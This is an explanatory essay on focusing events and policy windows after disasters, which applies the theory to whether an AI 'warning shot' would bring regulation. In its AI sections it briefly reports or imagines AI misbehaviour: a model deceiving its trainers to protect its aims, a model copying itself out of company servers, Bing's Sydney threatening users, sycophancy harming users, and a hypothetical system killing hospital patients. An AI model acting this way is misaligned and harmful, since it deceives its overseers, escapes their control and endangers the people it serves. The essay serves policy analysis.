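# Focusing events and policy windows after technology disasters

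## How a disaster can open the way to new law

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Plane crashes, oil spills and earthquakes are typical examples. In the months after such an event, a legislature sometimes passes a law that had little chance before. Since the 1970s, scholars have developed theories about when and why this happens.

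The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 is a simple case. Although it was a natural disaster, the theory covers those as well as technological ones. The earthquake wrecked school buildings near Los Angeles, and California passed the Field Act that year to require better-built schools. Earlier earthquakes in the state had led to more denial than legislation. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) recounts that California's boosters played down the danger after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and again after the one in Santa Barbara in 1925. But scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, and by 1925 people in Santa Barbara recognized that building codes needed rules on earthquakes. So in 1933 the state had visible damage close to its largest city, experts to consult, and a remedy to adopt. Most theories of focusing events concern how these conditions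 come together.

### Three streams and a policy window

The best-known account is in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transportation policy to learn why some issues reach the agenda, the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time, while others never do. He borrowed from a theory of organizations called the "garbage can model", in which people come and go while decisions are being made and nobody fully understands what a decision will lead to. On this view, lawmaking does not move in order from a problem to its analysis and then to a solution.

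Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of one another. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about these conditions from indicators (statistics such as the crime rate), feedback on existing programs, and focusing events. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of the party balance in government, the wishes of interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning the public's mood as elected officials perceive it.

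A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. It opens when the streams meet. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), people must be paying close attention to a problem at the same time as a workable solution exists and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so somebody usually has to prepare one beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows open but most close before anyone uses them.

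This helps to explain why the content of a post-disaster law is often older than the disaster. The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed in the weeks after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, made it easier to prosecute crimes related to terrorism. Birkland (2019) writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that many and perhaps most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The national commission that investigated the attacks was not created until more than a year after they happened. Congress could pass the law before studying the causes because the text was largely ready.

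Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people or groups who keep such proposals ready and invest time and reputation in getting them adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Before a disaster, they mostly refine their proposal and look for allies. Afterward, they have to move fast to present the disaster as proof that existing policy failed, and to argue that their proposal would have prevented it or reduced its harm.

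Passing a law after a disaster can take years of advocacy. The first ideas for a national earthquake policy in the United States followed the Alaska earthquake of 1964, but Congress did not pass the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act until 1977. According to Birkland, scientific societies kept promoting the issue in the meantime, together with entrepreneurs such as Senator Cranston and Frank Press, who became President Carter's science adviser. No comparable group of experts pressed for a hurricane program, and the federal program on wind hazards dates only from 2004. The contrast suggests that entrepreneurs matter, but it does not isolate their effect, because the two hazards differ in other ways. Birkland notes, for example, that hurricanes come with a warning, and that reducing the damage they do depends on limits on land use, which voters generally dislike.

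### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" more broadly than most of his successors do. He included crises and disasters, powerful symbols that catch on, and the personal experiences of policymakers. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

Thomas Birkland, whose 1997 book *After Disaster* made focusing events a subject of study in their own right, kept disasters in the category but dropped symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. His reason, as he later explained it, was that only a disaster happens at a particular time and place. Advocates make and spread symbols constantly, and Kingdon thought that a symbol mostly reinforces something people already vaguely sense. A policymaker's personal experience may well explain that person's zeal, and a shrewd advocate can exploit it,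 but it isn't an event that a whole policy community can point to. A disaster also has a size that researchers can measure. They can count the dead, estimate the cost of the damage, and compare the attention before and after, as Birkland went on to do.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition from the 1997 book in full. Each of the definition's several parts excludes something.

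A focusing event happens suddenly, unlike problems that worsen gradually and that officials track through indicators. Because it is sudden, nobody in the field can plan it to gain an advantage, as they might plan a protest rally. Specialists may expect such an event one day, but they do not know where or when it will happen.

The event is relatively rare. If similar disasters became frequent, Birkland suggests, they might stop working as focusing events at all.

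The event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. An event that hurt few people or none can therefore meet this condition if it revealed a larger danger.

The harm from a focusing event falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable area or on a "community of interest", a group that shares a concern but not necessarily a location. Kingdon noticed that the concentration of harm matters in transportation. Flying is safer than driving, but airliner crashes get more attention because they kill many people at once, while road deaths are scattered over thousands of accidents.

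Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", so officials and companies who would prefer to keep the matter among themselves have no head start.

DeLeo and colleagues tested Covid-19 against these conditions. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it was not sudden for American policymakers, who had weeks of notice from China. It was also global instead of local, and health officials knew of it before most of the public did. It therefore did not meet the definition of a focusing event, yet it dominated Congress's agenda in 2020 as few disasters have. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, and that case counts can have much the same effect as a single shock if they climb fast enough. A strict definition makes events easier to compare, but things outside it can also move an agenda.

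Birkland's full term is *potential* focusing event, because an event can have every feature in the definition and still change nothing. Researchers can establish whether an event focused attention only by watching what followed, and Birkland generally looked at the two years afterwards. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains past events but does not forecast which future ones will matter. The same is true of Kingdon's windows, since it is much harder to tell that a window is open the day after an accident than once a law has passed.

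Hindsight is a second difficulty. Scholars tend to study fields in which disasters are common, and Birkland concedes that they may be selecting cases by their outcome. Disasters that led to no new law attract fewer books, so anyone who reads only the famous cases will overestimate how often a disaster leads to a law. The theory does support some conditional expectations. DeLeo and colleagues report research in which single events usually failed to open a policy window, while repeated experience of the same problem did open one. Birkland expects many explanations and proposals in the first days, then steadily fewer as people discover which are feasible.

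The rush of explanations after a disaster has led Birkland to revise part of his theory. He had assumed that a disaster brings causes into focus, so that debate settles on a few remedies. By 2019 he thought this too mechanical. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed the availability of guns, but also video games, lax parenting and poor funding of school programs. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security, measures it had the power to take and could agree on, whatever their relation to the cause. In Birkland's revised account, people compete to define what a disaster means, and those who win have a large say in what the law contains.

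### How public concern rises and fades

The most influential explanation of why policy windows close predates Kingdon's book. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public concern about most domestic problems in America follows an "issue-attention cycle" rather than tracking the severity of the problem. Conditions are usually worse before the public takes an interest than when it does.

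Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the first, the "pre-problem stage", a bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but few others have noticed it. In the second, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", a dramatic series of events or some other cause makes the public aware of the problem, and people are both alarmed and confident that society can solve it fairly quickly. Downs thought this confidence was particularly American, because voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. A focusing event can set off this second stage.

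In Downs's third stage, people come to realize that a solution would take money and also require some people to give up benefits. Many problems persist because their causes benefit somebody, often millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but they also give their owners a mobility they do not want to surrender. After this realization, the fourth stage, a gradual decline of interest, follows almost imperceptibly. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm.

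Downs called the last stage the "post-problem stage", when public interest returns only in short bursts. But the agencies and programs that the government created at the height of concern nearly always survive. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, which was still operating after poverty had stopped being a central public issue. Problems that have been through the cycle also receive more attention on average than problems the public has not yet discovered.

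Only some problems go through the cycle. Downs wrote that a problem is most likely to do so when only a minority suffers from it, when the suffering results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Riots, for example, held the public's attention while television showed them every night, but the public lost interest when the coverage declined.

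Downs supported the cycle with illustrations rather than measurements, and he allowed the length of each stage to vary between issues, so the cycle cannot predict when a window will close. But both sides know the order of the stages, and this shapes how they behave after a disaster. According to Birkland, those who want a new law try to connect it to the event while alarm is high, while opponents need only delay until the discussion turns to costs. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, has used delay after school shootings, arguing that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in haste.

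Scholars disagree somewhat about what remains after concern fades. DeLeo and colleagues contrast Downs with Birkland, who argues that a focusing event can leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. They cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The contrast seems overdrawn, because Downs also stressed the institutions that survive the cycle. On both accounts, it is important to pass durable legislation before interest declines.

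### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon and Downs say less about why policy stays the same for so long. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed that question in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Their answer is called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change.

Government deals with too many subjects for its leaders to follow them all, so most of the work is done in what political scientists call subsystems, each made up of an agency, a few legislators and the interested industry or profession. In a later restatement, Baumgartner and Jones describe American policy as a mosaic in which some subjects stay in these subsystems and get little public attention. A group that handles a subject almost alone holds a policy monopoly. A favorable "policy image", a widely accepted way of understanding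 the subject, protects the monopoly. As long as outsiders see a technology as beneficial and its regulation as a technical matter, they have no reason to interfere.

An accident can disrupt a policy subsystem, the group of specialists who normally handle a subject, because more attention to a subject usually means more negative attention. News coverage focuses on what went wrong, the subject's image changes, and legislators and agencies that had left it to the specialists begin to claim a say. Subsystems can work on hundreds of subjects in parallel, but a president and a full Congress can take up only a few at a time. When a subject reaches that level, people with no stake in the old policy get to decide on it, and the change can be large.

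Civilian nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples. In its early decades, it was seen as a source of cheap, abundant and safe energy, and the field was run by the Atomic Energy Commission, which was charged with promoting the technology, and a single joint committee of Congress. By the mid-1970s, nuclear power was generally seen as a risky technology that needed careful regulation. Several congressional committees were involved, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was meant to police the industry more than promote it. Birkland points out that Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the old subsystem to 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

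So a policy monopoly can break up without a great disaster, and a disaster that comes late may get the credit for changes already under way. Birkland concludes from cases like this one that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create new politics by itself. Kingdon similarly wrote that focusing events need an accompaniment, meaning ideas and worries already in circulation.

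### Attention, law and risk

When people say that a disaster "changed everything", they may mean that everyone talked about it, that a legislature passed a law, or that the danger decreased. Any of these can happen without the others.

Attention is the easiest to measure. Researchers count newspaper stories, bills, witnesses at hearings, or entries in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debate in Congress. An issue's salience, meaning its prominence among the public or lawmakers relative to other issues, nearly always rises after a serious disaster, but that does not mean a law will pass. School shootings have drawn intense attention in the United States for decades, yet DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom lead to a change of policy. On a subject as divisive as guns, more attention can simply lead each side to promote its own account of the problem more heavily.

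The passage of a law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it. Many such laws only put more money into existing programs, without any review of whether those programs work. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to Covid-19, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws provided economic support, funded testing and care, and loosened rules for existing programs. None was designed to change policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. Congress did correct a loan program for small businesses after owners complained about its terms. This shows a limited kind of learning, about how to make a policy tool work better, which is different from rethinking what causes a problem.

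Whether the risk then falls is the hardest thing to establish. That depends on what duties the law contains, when they take effect, and whether anyone enforces them. The risk can also fall without a new law if a company or a regulator corrects the fault on its own. Because these disasters are rare, several years without one are weak evidence that a law worked, since the same might well have happened without the law.

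## Four views on whether a disaster would bring AI under law

Theories of focusing events explain past disasters, so using them to forecast the politics of AI means extending them to one that has not happened. People who work on AI policy have reached four conclusions, and a person can hold more than one of them. Some expect a crisis to break a political deadlock and want governments to prepare for it. Some think the public would misread an AI disaster, or that no disaster will occur that helps bring about regulation. Others think leaders will act without a disaster once they understand that their own lives are at risk. A fourth group, with roots in law and the social sciences, worries that frightened legislators would pass a bad law.

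Much of the debate uses the term *warning shot* for an event short of catastrophe that alerts people to a greater danger.

### A crisis as the way past deadlock

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for expecting a crisis to bring rules. They argue that binding international rules on AI have stalled for reasons that better summits cannot fix. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its companies' training methods or model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Britain and the European Union are anxious about growth and have moved away from strict rules, while many poorer countries mainly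 want access to the technology. No international institution can make any of them comply.

On this account, each government is following its own interests and will keep doing so until inaction becomes too harmful, as it could in a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine AI failures that spread through financial markets and freeze them, autonomous weapons that cross an agreed line and provoke a deadly response, or a model that people wrongly assumed was under control. After such an event, leaders have to decide quickly, and those who would normally block an agreement have less power to do so.

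Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises often produce governance "of some kind", and that its quality depends on what people prepared beforehand. They draw this conclusion from the financial crisis of 2008, a global cyberattack in 2017 and Covid-19. They deny that crises are desirable and do not promise that the resulting rules would be good. Countries and companies that have prepared nothing will have to follow rules that others wrote.

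They mainly recommend drafting agreements now and keeping them ready. Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States had led the drafting of a complete text years before enough governments were willing to adopt it, so agreement came quickly once they were. An AI treaty would need separate modules, since nobody knows whether the crisis will involve weapons, banks or a pathogen. Governments would also decide in advance which events trigger emergency powers, and would give their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in a crisis.

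Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction have made similar plans. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that things would go from apparently fine to hopeless with no meaningful warning. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, this assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI systems' abilities have turned out to be very uneven. An uneven system might be capable enough to attempt something dangerous but still fail in public. Yet almost nobody, according to the essay, is working out what to do if that happens. The question has also reached professionals who help companies comply with the law. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), a report from a conference in Dublin, has a headline question about which "shock event" governments would be unable to ignore.

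In Kingdon's terms, these campaigners expect a warning shot to act mainly on the problem stream, so proposals and political support must already exist. They put more weight than Chatham House does on detecting the event. Outsiders may never learn that a model tried to copy itself out of a company's servers unless the company tests for this and reports it, or an employee leaks it. The campaigners also want an explanation ready for the first two or three days, because they believe early news coverage largely determines whether people see one faulty product or a problem with the way companies develop AI.

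Without that preparation, the same event could push governments in the opposite direction. Suppose investigators had proved that Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident. Governments might have agreed to stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but they might equally have expanded their own programs to acquire such a powerful technology and become more secretive about them.

Others in the debate have pointed to obstacles that planning may not remove. The companies best placed to discover a warning shot are also the ones that publicity would hurt most. If many businesses already depend on the AI system that failed, a quick patch will look cheaper than switching it off. The campaigners insist that nobody should try to cause a warning shot, and that a good strategy should work even if none comes.

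### Warning shots that nobody recognizes

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) rejects the hope that a small disaster will rescue the AI safety movement. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, but her main argument is that the deaths it caused would probably achieve nothing.

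She imagines an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a relative of one victim suspects murder. Many people have settled on an explanation before anyone grasps the scale of the deaths, and much of the public has lost interest before investigators establish the true cause. Some of those who accept the true cause argue about whether such patients should have been on life support at all. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

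From this, Elmore concludes that the effect of a warning shot depends mostly on what people understand before the event. A person must already know that this kind of event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognize it quickly when it comes, and see what to do next. Her example is her own reaction to the release of ChatGPT. She knew something about linguistics and computer science, and had thought about whether a machine could ever use language as people do. When she saw a computer hold a conversation, she concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime, though millions of other people saw the same program and did not draw that conclusion. Within months, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US.

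Her examples of wasted warnings come from AI research. She says people in AI safety had long held that evidence of a model deceiving its trainers to protect its own aims would be a reason to stop. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic produced such behavior, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the chance to act passed. Some readers objected that a research paper isn't the kind of shock that moves politics. This is a fair objection to the example, since few voters had heard of the experiment, but it doesn't address her hospital story.

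Elmore advises persuading people now, with the evidence that already exists. One reply was that windows of opportunity still matter for tactics, because campaigners who expect them will keep proposals in reserve and avoid using up their credibility on every minor incident. Elmore agreed with these suggestions. She and the Chatham House paper both call for groundwork, but the paper focuses mostly on treaties and institutions, while she focuses mostly on the beliefs of ordinary people.

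In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern raises a more radical objection, that the concept of a warning shot is circular. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Skeptics promise to take a risk seriously once a warning shot occurs, but by "warning shot" they mean whatever event would persuade them, so the promise commits them to nothing. A true warning shot also hurts nobody, which makes it easy to dismiss.

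Gwern uses the example of Sydney, a persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Because the chatbot obviously could do neither, people found the threats funny and set them to music, while Microsoft treated the behavior as a bug to patch. Gwern expects the first attempts at deception by any AI system to look equally amateurish. He compares them to a small child's threats, which are amusing only because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults.

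The same ambiguity affects near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. People can conclude from the false alarms of the Cold War that the world was lucky or that the system worked, since no city suffered a nuclear attack. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had learned to tolerate a long series of earlier faults because those faults caused no harm, a process known as the normalization of deviance.

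Part of this objection depends on how "warning shot" is defined. Many people in the debate use the term for a real disaster, on the scale of a major terrorist attack, that does undeniable harm and warns of something even worse. Nobody would laugh at such a disaster, but people could still interpret it in different ways. If criminals used a rogue AI system to do a trillion dollars of damage, the public might see it as a warning about hackers. Birkland's term *potential focusing event* avoids the circularity because it leaves open whether the event persuaded anyone.

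Researchers who want an immediate halt to work on the most advanced AI have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to restraints on AI development.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen, given what people know today. |
| Timely | It comes while governments can still prevent something worse. |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. |
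| Sudden | The harm comes over a short period, so that society experiences a single moment. |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change. |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not this is true. |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more. |
| Response available | A credible proposal and well-placed advocates are ready. |

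Birkland's definition of a focusing event also includes suddenness and harm. The important additions are attribution and backlash. Neither is an issue after a plane crash, because the plane's involvement is clear and nobody responds by calling for planes to be built faster.

A disaster involving AI could be hard to trace to the technology, and it could also increase demand for it. A pandemic started with the help of AI would be sudden and visceral. But scientists have not settled where Covid-19 came from, and finding out whether a chatbot had helped would be even harder. Researchers would also use AI to find treatments, so governments might end up spending more on the technology. Military uses could have the same effect, because a general who sees AI double the speed of an operation would want more of it.

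An attack on infrastructure would be a stronger focusing event in some respects. When criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down a pipeline that carried fuel to the southeastern United States, and drivers queued for gasoline. Americans paid far more attention to this than to security specialists' warnings, and more than to technically more impressive attacks on Ukraine's power grid. But if AI carried out such an attack, companies could argue that the best defense is more AI.

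The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should act now. They graded imaginary events as pass, fail or uncertain on each criterion, so their conclusion depends heavily on their judgment. An event that fails several criteria could still help pass a modest law that later events strengthen. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but doubt there is time for it.

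Even mass death might not persuade the skeptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study of how people would revise their estimates of the danger. An escalating series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised skeptics' estimate only from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent, which is still low enough for a skeptic to oppose drastic measures. People may react differently to a real disaster than to a hypothetical one. Lawmakers could also respond to 100,000 deaths without believing in any larger danger.

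Even if people recognized the warning, they might not know what to change. *Will there be warning shots?* comes from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. It explains that when a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without working out exactly what went wrong. Sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which users had suffered psychosis or died by suicide. A law requiring companies to fix the cause of a failure would have little effect if nobody could find the cause.

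### Acting without a disaster

A third group thinks both sides of this argument concede too much. In August 2026, some people in AI safety challenged the common assumption that governments will do nothing until an AI system causes a catastrophe, saying it is based on the wrong comparison.

When a chemical plant explodes or an airliner crashes, the politicians who neglected the risk are rarely among the dead. They can safely wait until public anger forces them to act, and may prefer to. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, including presidents and their families, and might do so without any smaller disaster beforehand. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like the threat of war with a rival power, which governments prepare for by building an army before they are invaded.

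The preferred historical comparison is the atomic bomb. Governments grasped its destructive potential before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they could not agree on the details. This supports the claim that leaders can take an unprecedented danger seriously on the word of experts, but it is much weaker evidence that they will restrain the technology. Governments first used their early understanding of the bomb to build it, and a decades-long arms race followed the disagreement over disarmament.

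The other arguments for this view concern the public. People become alarmed about many things that are less dangerous than AI, or not dangerous at all, so alarm does not seem to require deaths. On this account, people lack attention and an understanding of the situation, and both can come from expert statements, minor incidents or job losses. Proponents report that concern has grown for more than fifteen years, and especially fast since the beginning of 2026. They also find it insulting to plan around a disaster, because doing so assumes that ordinary people are too stupid to understand a danger until it has killed some of them.

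The main objection came from a reader who thought this view too optimistic about how people form beliefs. The reader argued that most beliefs have an emotional basis, and that people change them after a visceral experience, seldom after an abstract prediction. The reader thought fiction could have some of the same effect as a real disaster, whether through detailed scenarios of how AI might go wrong, short films or even a video game. Kingdon's broad definition of a focusing event would probably cover these, though Birkland's would not.

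Some evidence suggests that regulators respond to AI even without a disaster. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, another analysis on LessWrong, combines global news coverage and search data with a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of regulatory events concerning AI rose from 0.15 to 1 a month. Coverage of AI was more positive then than in any other sustained period, so attention may lead to regulation even when the news is good. But the timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the increase, and the count does not measure how strict the rules were. Nor does the increase suggest that leaders acted out of fear for their own lives, which is what the argument from self-preservation predicts.

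Nuclear power is a partial precedent for leaders acting on argument alone, because its policy monopoly broke up before the accident at Three Mile Island. But that change took many years, and those who expect leaders to act this way on AI also believe there is little time.

### Laws made in alarm

The people in the previous three groups mostly want stronger rules and disagree about how to get them. Some scholars of risk have long asked whether the rules that follow an alarm are worth having. The best-known work in this tradition is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), in which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out to explain why Americans had become so afraid of dangers that the two scholars considered minor.

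Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The shortcut is often sensible for people with little time to investigate. Kuran and Sunstein showed how it can also spread an error through a whole society, in a process they call an *availability cascade*.

Public alarm usually begins when some people react to a striking event or claim. In an informational cascade, people who know little about the subject reasonably take this alarm as evidence and come to believe in the danger too. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet or join in because they do not want to seem callous or foolish. Each new expression of concern gives people another example to remember, which makes the danger seem more likely and dissent even harder. As doubters go quiet, a resident who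 at first thinks her neighbors are overreacting hears fewer and fewer people agree with her, and eventually wonders whether she has missed something.

A public reaction is a cascade only if people respond to one another. If millions of people see a disaster and each independently decides that something is dangerous, there is no cascade. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who try to start a cascade by publicizing selected incidents. These include companies as well as environmental groups, and many of them sincerely believe what they say. Some of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs would fit this description.

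Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. A neighborhood with a school grew up there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report residents' health fears. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the stories in 1978 and organized a campaign. That August the state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril", and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

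Scientists soon began to suggest that officials had exaggerated the danger, but people who questioned the danger risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980, a panel of experts reviewed the evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects. The review had little effect, and Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion in total. Later studies by the state's health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money could have saved many more lives if the government had spent it on improving diets, encouraging exercise or reducing smoking.

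Love Canal may be a less clear case than they suggest. Tests had found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, and it was not foolish in 1978 to worry about a school on top of 21,000 tons of chemicals. Superfund also paid for work at many other sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a law on waste sites before the national publicity of 1978, so the proposal came before the scare, as in Kingdon's theory.

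Their second example is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989, an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. After a television program publicized the estimate, demand for apples collapsed, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Some public health experts still defended the original alarm as sound science. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that they chose cases to illustrate their theory, and that a reader might reject one of the cases without rejecting the theory. Cases chosen for illustration cannot show how often alarm leads to bad law.

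Bad laws can last because the cascade eventually settles into what Kuran and Sunstein call an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing what they say in public. New evidence may then have little effect. Their proposed remedies are meant to slow the cascade. They want regulators to compare costs with benefits and submit their science to outside review, and they suggest a public website where anyone could look up the size of a risk.

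In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, the same facts and the same psychology can lead to panic or to calm, depending on the first reports. If those reports play down a danger, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, and a serious problem can go unaddressed for years. Kuran and Sunstein therefore accept that availability campaigns sometimes serve the public by breaking through apathy. On AI, this brings them closer to Elmore than their reputation might suggest. In her hospital story, too, the first explanations settle what most people believe, and the result is too little concern.

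The Israeli political scientist Moshe Maor studies policy overreaction, which he defines in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* as a policy that imposes social costs without benefits to offset them. The costs and benefits can be objective, perceived or both, so people who agree on a law's effects may still disagree about whether it is an overreaction. His earlier article *Policy overreaction* (2012) distinguishes four types, according to whether the event that prompted the policy was positive or negative and whether the government overestimated the information it had or judged it accurately.

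Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that politicians sometimes overreact on purpose, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters, and that they may also underreact on purpose. Most scholars had treated overreaction as a mistake. If Maor is right, better information would not be enough to prevent bad laws after a disaster, because a leader may want a measure despite knowing that it is excessive. The governor at Love Canal had an election to win, which could have given him a reason to act regardless of what he believed about the chemicals.

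Several writers have applied such arguments to AI. Frazier (2026), in *Beware of panic policies*, criticizes American state legislators for responding to public outcry over AI and urges them not to "move fast and ban things". The legal scholar Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, criticizes the broader belief that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking. Dickinson calls this belief "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong", and thinks the future needs protection from the law more than the law needs protection from the future. By May 2026, the same complaint had reached national politics, and the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) accused the Trump administration of abandoning its light-touch approach.

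Critics of Sunstein's approach doubt that experts can settle these questions. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) argues that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. For Kahan and colleagues, the hard task is to design procedures that are rational, answer to the public and respect different cultural outlooks. Similarly, people who agree on the probability of an AI accident may still disagree about whether a company has the right to run the risk.

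### Where the views part

The disagreement depends on a few questions, and past disasters can help answer most of them. The easiest to study is how long attention lasts. Chatham House expects a window to close as attention shifts or a new crisis begins, so it wants treaties ready in advance. Kuran and Sunstein describe a fear that lasted. In a 1987 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, nine years after Love Canal became national news, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. If attention can last that long, lawmakers have time to write a careful law after a disaster, but if it usually fades within months, they will have to pass whatever somebody has already drafted.

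The four views also disagree about what turns attention into law. Chatham House emphasizes existing institutions and prepared texts, while Elmore emphasizes what the public already believes. Those who think no disaster is necessary point to leaders' fear for themselves, and Maor points to leaders' fear of voters. Researchers can compare most of these explanations using accidents in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power, because some led to major laws while equally deadly ones did not. They cannot use these accidents to test the self-preservation argument, because none of them threatened everyone.

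It is harder to learn from history whether people would see an AI failure as a warning. Investigators may take months to establish the cause of an air crash or a chemical leak, but everybody knows at once which industry to question. After an AI failure, people may disagree mainly about which industry that is. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on this point, though most of them did far less harm than the disasters that made the theory famous.

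Finally, a law might come too late. Preparing for a crisis makes sense only if the first serious one leaves governments able to act, and if the rules take effect before something worse happens. Those who warn against panic tend to assume that a delay does little harm because lawmakers can correct a mistake later, but lawmakers might not get that chance if, as some people think, a single AI failure could kill everyone.

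## How much attention a disaster draws and how long it lasts

Chatham House expects attention to shift elsewhere soon after a crisis, while Kuran and Sunstein describe a fear of chemical waste that was still strong nine years later. Researchers have tried to settle such questions by counting testimony in Congress, newspaper stories, television broadcasts and internet searches, and comparing the counts with the size and type of the disaster. They know a fair amount about which events get attention but less about how long it lasts, and very few have traced it through to the passage of a law.

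### What Birkland counted

Birkland's 1997 book and 1998 article covered earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents. He wanted to know which features of an event draw more attention to it. He later explained that, besides deaths and damage, he recorded each event's scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the agenda grew around the event. Much of his evidence came from congressional testimony.

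In the resulting model, attention depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, scope, how many groups mobilize to speak about the issue, and the tone of what they say about existing policy. According to Birkland, the model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquakes involve more politics. Earthquake specialists had a program to argue for, so the tone of the debate helped explain how large it grew.

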